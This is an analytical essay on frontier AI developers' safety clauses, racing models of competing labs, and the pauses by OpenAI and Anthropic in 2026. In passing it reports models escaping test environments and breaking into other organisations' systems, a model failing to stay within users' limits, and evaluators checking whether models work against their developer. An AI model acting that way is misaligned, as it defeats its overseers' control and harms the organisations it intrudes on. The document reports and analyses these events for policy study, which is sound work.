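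Williams and colleagues also thought a developer that relaxed its safeguards might be liable in court. In their analogy, a worker gets a fatal disease after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all of them liable. A developer that had once recognised a danger and protected people against it would find it especially hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

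### Which baseline to use

The disagreement over the clauses is partly about what to compare a model with. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen distinguished a pre-AI baseline, which is a world without modern AI (such as one with only the technology of 2023), from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently say which one they used, and warned that under a post-AI baseline every model could look safe while the total risk became unacceptable.

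Later writers mostly agree about this danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI developers with mature safety-critical industries, which judge their systems against a stable baseline. Among AI developers, the baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model, or a competitor's model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that comparing new models with older AI systems can lead people to treat growing danger as acceptable progress.

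*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using marginal risk to compare a model with standard tools such as internet search. It rejects a comparison with every available model, because some widely available ones already lack adequate safeguards and would then help define what is normal.

A moving baseline can also raise standards. European transport regulators apply a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. When someone builds a safer railway, the requirement for the next one rises. A relaxation clause uses the worst relevant competitor as its reference point, so the baseline moves down.

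### The case for the clauses

Fixed standards have problems too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a report in 2025, when its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It argued that a standard set once and never adjusted would be clear and consistent but "could handicap development" if others proceeded with weaker safeguards. It doubted that developers could sustain such a standard without industry-wide or international rules. It also pointed out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a 2023 baseline might become outdated.

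The Frontier Model Forum's members have an obvious interest in this argument, but the Forum acknowledged a drawback of the alternative. It described "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up although none would cross a threshold on its own. It also warned that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone. It suggested that developers could promise to be as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same.

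That would stop a developer from being the first to relax its safeguards, which matters because every series of relaxations needs someone to start it. But the promise would be much weaker if "the current baseline" meant whatever the least careful developer was doing. A safer baseline would be the level that most of the careful developers have already reached, kept there even if one of them fell back.

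A separate argument is that a pause by only one developer can increase total risk. This is Anthropic's main reason for its 2026 policy, and it is plausible when a careless rival would take over the pausing developer's customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers A and B each have 100 million users. A's chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each year, and B's harms ten in a million.

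| What A does | People harmed each year |
|---|---|
| Stays on the market with its safeguards | 1,100 |
| Withdraws, and all its users move to B | 2,000 |
| Stays on the market, but with B's weaker safeguards | 2,000 |

In this example, A is right not to withdraw, but lowering its safeguards to B's level would do just as much harm as withdrawing. The argument against a lone pause therefore supports a relaxation clause only if A cannot stay on the market with strong safeguards. Williams and colleagues suspected that companies worry about this competitive disadvantage, although no company said so in its framework at the time.

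### What each side needs to be true

The critics' prediction of an industry-wide decline depends on several claims:

- Several developers would actually use their clauses, and would measure each new relaxation against what the others had done by then.
- Each further weakly protected model adds real danger.
- Without the clauses, these developers would have kept stronger safeguards. If they would have abandoned them anyway, the clauses at least make them explain themselves.
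- No regulator would set a minimum in time.

The defence of the clauses needs a different set of claims to hold:

- The careless rival would have been careless whatever anyone else did, so the baseline really is outside the developer's control.
- The developer can judge the rival's model and safeguards accurately despite its own interest in the answer.
- Strong safeguards cost enough to threaten the developer's position, and its presence among the leading companies makes the world safer.

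The claim that the rival acts independently is probably the most important of these, and economists have recently tried to work out when competing developers would respond to each other.

### A model of three racing laboratories

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster competing laboratories develop AI than they would under a common rule, and why. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, set up the model like this:

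- The race runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.
- Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. It always spends 5% on safety research, and the rest serves customers.
- Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before models become more dangerous, but it also means spending longer with dangerous models.
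- A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them hoped to gain.
- A laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A head start of a year multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5.

Gan compares a race with a common rule by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the accumulated danger before anyone accepts it. Under a common rule, the required reduction is *r*, the monthly rate at which delayed money loses value. In a race, it is *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π, where *N* is the number of laboratories, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain.

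With three laboratories, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the required reduction is about 8.3% in a race and 0.25% under a common rule. The prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the difference, and the other 0.5 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

Gan took several numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the race at full speed lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. The results are:

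| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows almost to a stop and two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | Differs by laboratory | 57% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No prize for finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
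| Common rule without a time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize for finishing early, before any other change, closes 91% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory first has to count all the danger it creates, removing the prize afterwards accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger is more easily tempted by any gain from speed, including the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the three figures fall to 69%, 20% and 44%.

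A laboratory that slows almost to a stop achieves 27% of what the same restriction would achieve if it applied to all three. By the model's formula, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had continued at full speed. Because they also slowed a little, it fell to 57%.

This counts somewhat against the claim that a lone pause increases the total risk, but Gan also found cases in which rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. They respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only if the prize is more than *N* × (*N* − 2) times what each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of laboratories. The prize must be more than three times as large with three laboratories and more than fifteen times as large with five, so a lone slowdown may do less good in a more crowded industry. In the main calculation the prize is exactly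 three times as large, so rivals do not respond to a small slowdown and slow down only after a large one.

The model cannot settle the argument about one laboratory pausing alone, because it treats all laboratories as equally careful. Anthropic feared that the least careful developers would take the lead. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals and any influence that a leading company has on policy.

Gan acknowledges other limits:

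- Each laboratory chooses one share and keeps it for the whole race. None can promise to slow down if the others do, so the model compares a lone promise with a binding rule and leaves out conditional commitments.
- Income from customers does not affect the laboratories' choices, and the common rule maximises the laboratories' own gains, not the public's.
- Gan set the strength of the prize so that the laboratories would choose to spend half their computing power on capability. The finding that the prize explains most of the race therefore follows partly from this assumption.
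- If the race at full speed would last less than about 13 months, or would end in catastrophe less than about 12% of the time, no strength of prize reproduces that choice.

In this model, stronger safety efforts lower the risk, but laboratories also race harder, which offsets part of the benefit. If every laboratory uses 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, while the share used for capability rises to 75%. Under a common rule with the same safety effort, the chance of catastrophe is about 4%. This suggests that an agreement on safeguards alone, which is mostly what the competitor-dependent clauses concern, would leave much of the pressure to hurry.

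### Models in which developers respond to each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow what Gan's model rules out. Two firms that care only about profit choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is low, the firms can go on racing indefinitely.
- If it is intermediate, either outcome can sustain itself. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, and both can keep to a safe pace if each expects the other to.
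- If it is high, a safe pace can sustain itself and racing cannot.

A reciprocal commitment could help most in the intermediate case, because the same two firms might race or hold back depending on what each expects the other to do. A relaxation clause could also help there, but using it by mistake, as in the payoff example, could lead both firms to race. According to Gan, a safe pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden and easier when firms also care about harm to the public.

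In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan studied a pause between two countries that may cheat in secret. They can sustain the pause if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed work would catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. In one example, cooperation can last until about month 19. If something similar is true of companies, a developer that holds back because its rivals do would need to check on them more often as the pause went on, and the evidence that first justified the pause might not be enough a year later.

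## What have developers done when their rivals did not slow down?

There seems to be no public evidence that any developer has invoked a competitor-dependent clause. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back several models and training runs, usually for a few weeks, without requiring their rivals to do the same. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all continued to release models in those months.

### Has any developer used a clause?

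If OpenAI used its relaxation clause, it would have to say so publicly. It reported no such use in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its August post explaining its pauses, or in its November call for shared standards. The changes it described in August, such as monitoring more of its training and testing, make its requirements stricter.

Some people outside the company were making the kind of argument the clause allows. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reported that Nick Mo, who runs the security company Ridge Security Technology, said open-weight models already had abilities similar to Astra's and criminals were using versions without safeguards. He thought that limiting legitimate customers only made defence harder. But open-weight models had probably not reached the Critical level, so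 they may not have given OpenAI grounds to invoke the clause. OpenAI tightened its safeguards, and Pachocki treated progress elsewhere as a reason to hurry. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that he told reporters OpenAI had to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

The lack of an announcement is much weaker evidence of whether rivals' models influenced the Safety Advisory Group. Developers can also reduce precautions without any clause that allows it. Four days before OpenAI published its clause in April 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had cut safety testing from months to days.

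Anthropic dropped its own relaxation clause in February 2026, so the relevant question is whether its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust have approved a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. Press coverage of the company's November delay doesn't mention such an approval, but this is weak evidence that none was given, because Anthropic would set out a marginal risk analysis in its Risk Reports and can redact parts of them. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic has justified a model this way.

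### The pauses and delays of 2026

The table lists the main cases. Several followed incidents in which the companies' own models escaped from test environments or broke into other organisations' systems.

| Developer | When | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February to June | General release of Mythos | About four months | Too dangerous for the public |
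| OpenAI | August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Varied by project | Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity |
| OpenAI | August | Reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Securing research systems and extending monitoring |
| OpenAI | August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Testing safeguards and gathering evidence of alignment |
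| OpenAI | September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Safety and security work |
| OpenAI | From September | Release of GPT‑6.1 Astra, planned for October | Apparently still held back on 18 November | More time to meet safety standards |
| Anthropic | November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Protecting the weights and improving alignment |
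| Anthropic | Announced in November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Time for people to study the model |
| Anthropic | Announced in November | General release of new frontier models | No fixed end | Better detection of misuse |

Anthropic began holding back Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities, in the same month that it dropped its general promise to pause. In April it announced the model and called it too dangerous for the public, although an unauthorised group gained access to it that day, according to the blog Tech Trenches. It released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, who works on Anthropic's products, said the company was "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost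 much of its lead of several months by waiting.

A company that holds back a release can usually still use the model in its own research. It mainly loses revenue, and it may even pull further ahead in research. OpenAI's pauses in August and September were different because they interrupted the research itself.

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then checked each project separately. On 7 August it paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules. Altman said the company needed "a little longer" but "hopefully not too long", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and said its largest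 planned run was on hold. A significant number of Astra projects were still waiting, and the company was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and released Astra in September.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development because of safety concerns, and that its framework had committed it to a pause at the Critical level. The pause is therefore probably the best example so far of a written pause commitment affecting what a developer does. But OpenAI also attributed the slowdown to an earlier security failure, so the framework doesn't explain all of it.

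The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work but lasted only 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra later that month because it did not reliably stay within users' limits in internal tests. By November OpenAI was presenting such delays as a normal part of its process, and in its post on managing frontier risk it accepted that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

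Anthropic first disclosed in October, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. Anthropic had planned to start the run in November, so it had not begun, although NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* described the delay as a halt. On 30 November, Amodei gave the dates, added better alignment as a reason, and said that no actual or suspected incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects are continuing, and Anthropic will wait longer if its safety and security work is not good enough by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

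Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the 14-day limit applies to each model that "advances the frontier". During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but can use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls the limit an experiment and a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people.

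### What the pauses cost

The companies describe the setbacks to their work in strong terms but give few figures. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November of "a real competitive cost" from the September pause. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that OpenAI had paused 25% of its production engineering projects to free engineers for a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

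Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety, security and monitoring work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. This may matter more than the six weeks, since those employees would otherwise be making models more capable, and the effect could last long after January.

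Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer is three months ahead and its rival moves at the same speed, one such delay uses up nearly half the lead, and a second would leave it about a week ahead. METR, which spent eleven weeks working inside Anthropic, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times). At that speed, a six-week halt would lose as much progress as a halt of about 12 weeks would have earlier (8 to 18 weeks across METR's range). The actual loss is smaller because Anthropic's research has not stopped.

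The 14-day limit probably slows a developer much less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer trains four frontier models a year and each makes research 10% faster than the one before. With a 14-day wait, it would use the older model for capabilities research on 56 days a year and lose five to six days of work. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, it would lose 24 to 36 days, and at 90 days it would spend nearly the whole year using the model before its newest one. This difference may explain why a company might accept a 14-day limit on its own but want a law for a longer one.

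### What rivals did in the same months

Google appears to have released models faster. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counted four Gemini 4 frontier models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a coding index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Freedom Bunker is a weak source for this because it reposts other people's reporting and commentary. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process that Anthropic's 14-day limit is meant to slow.

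Frequent releases do not prove that Google was careless, since a company can release several models from training it finished earlier. Google also initially restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September call to slow down. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that month that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety for several weeks, but he did not say what the work involved.

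OpenAI and Anthropic also competed with each other during these pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's 11-day pause. On 5 November, shortly after Anthropic had told investors about its delay, OpenAI launched a cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber. According to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026), OpenAI at first offered the model only to a few approved customers. Four days after the launch, Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos.

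Open-weight developers, many of them Chinese, were also catching up. Mozilla estimated in a September report that they were just over four months behind the leading closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. If that is right, Anthropic held back Mythos for about as long as an open-weight developer takes to catch up.

### Did they hold back alone?

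OpenAI announced its August pauses without making them conditional on what its rivals did, and Amodei described Anthropic's measures as voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic delayed its next model although it had argued in February against pausing alone. Appendix A of its policy probably did not require the delay, because no company seemed to have a clear lead. So some developers will hold back even when their rivals do not.

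The record so far fits Karnofsky's narrower claim that a commitment would not make a developer pause alone for long. OpenAI's two general pauses in training lasted 25 days in total. Anthropic's has lasted six weeks and may get longer, but it is still shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading companies. Developers can accept a pause of this length without much assurance about their rivals. No developer has tried a six-month pause, which would be a much harder test.

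Some of the restraint also served the companies' own interests. OpenAI was repairing research systems that its own models had escaped from, which it would have had good reasons to do even with no rivals and no framework. Anthropic had a commercial reason to protect its weights, because a thief could use them to compete with it. Mythos is better evidence of costly restraint, since Anthropic could have sold a strong model and chose to wait. But a company might hold back a hacking tool mainly because it fears blame or lawsuits.

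Rivals' conduct may also have made the November delay easier. In the LessWrong comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley pointed out that OpenAI had already slowed by about the same amount because of its safety problems. He also thought Chinese companies might be falling behind because American ones had made their models harder to copy. If so, Anthropic was giving up less than it seemed. But neither company presented its pauses as a response to the other's, so this remains a guess.

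Dearnaley used a rough calculation to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%, even though 20% is a terrible risk. The calculation depends on the gap between the two figures, which Anthropic has an obvious interest in overestimating. It also leaves out shorter delays, which can lower the risk without changing who builds the AI first.

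Amodei has made one promise that doesn't depend on rivals. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and wrote in his November essay that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This goes further than Anthropic's policy, but it applies only if the company itself changes its mind. Mowshowitz saw no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would notice that it was wrong, or why it would then stop.

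Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives a reason for doubt. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the company would accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals did not, but wanted any other slowdown to be industry-wide. In his reading, Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A month later, Anthropic adopted the 14-day limit by itself. This was more than he had expected, but the limit is small enough to leave that plan largely intact.

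### Calls for rules that would cover everyone

After their pauses, both companies asked for common rules. In September, OpenAI called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Both companies published further proposals on 30 November. This is roughly what one would expect from companies that can bear a short pause alone but not a long one.

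One would also expect this from companies that want to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, argued that the leading laboratories could use calls for stricter safety to keep their lead, because they would set the rules for everyone else. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are "very genuinely held". But he also told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic have little to protect them from cheaper competitors and are under pressure to raise money.

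Both explanations may be true. Gomez's criticism is stronger against rules that are expensive for any company to follow than against pauses, which burden only the company that pauses. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would not have needed to delay its own model. But if the delay does the company little harm, it may be worth accepting for the credibility it gives the company's proposals.

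### Can outsiders tell that a pause happened?

All these dates and reasons come from the companies. Tech Trenches, the most detailed critic of Anthropic's delay, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and nobody will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. In June the blog criticised Anthropic's pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, arguing that one of them never would. It now argues that the new delay does not depend on rivals but still ends whenever Anthropic decides.

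The timing made critics more suspicious, because Amodei published his essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The shares rose by about 7% on the day of the essay, but index funds were also having to buy them, so it is hard to know how much the essay contributed. Investors, at least, do not seem to have considered six weeks a serious loss.

A delay in pretraining is also easy to confuse with an ordinary gap between models. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now use its computing power for later stages of their training. If so, the company might have had little use for the November slot. It could answer the question by publishing how it used its computing power before and during the delay, but rivals would also learn a lot about its plans from those figures.

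The 14-day limit is even harder to check. The same project can count as capabilities research or safety research, and Anthropic decides which. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could make that decision. But according to Tech Trenches, he doesn't say that anyone will check whether the limit is kept, record which projects used the new model, or publish the record.

These criticisms have some answers. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its stock market filing, where a false statement could bring legal trouble, and for this reason even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something. One commenter expected that an employee would expose a fake pause, and another thought Anthropic would gain too little from faking one to risk its reputation. These are reasons to believe there was a delay, but they are little evidence that it was as long or as costly as Anthropic claims.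 OpenAI's pauses are not backed by a prospectus, though many of its employees would have noticed if their work had not stopped.

The companies have responded mainly by embedding outside evaluators. METR worked inside Anthropic and measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called them good choices, despite the limits on their access.

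Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, a team of six will spend four months at the company and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

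Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for working against OpenAI, whether the models do so in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. These questions do not cover the dates of training runs, so even a favourable report would not confirm how long OpenAI stopped in September or what it gave up.
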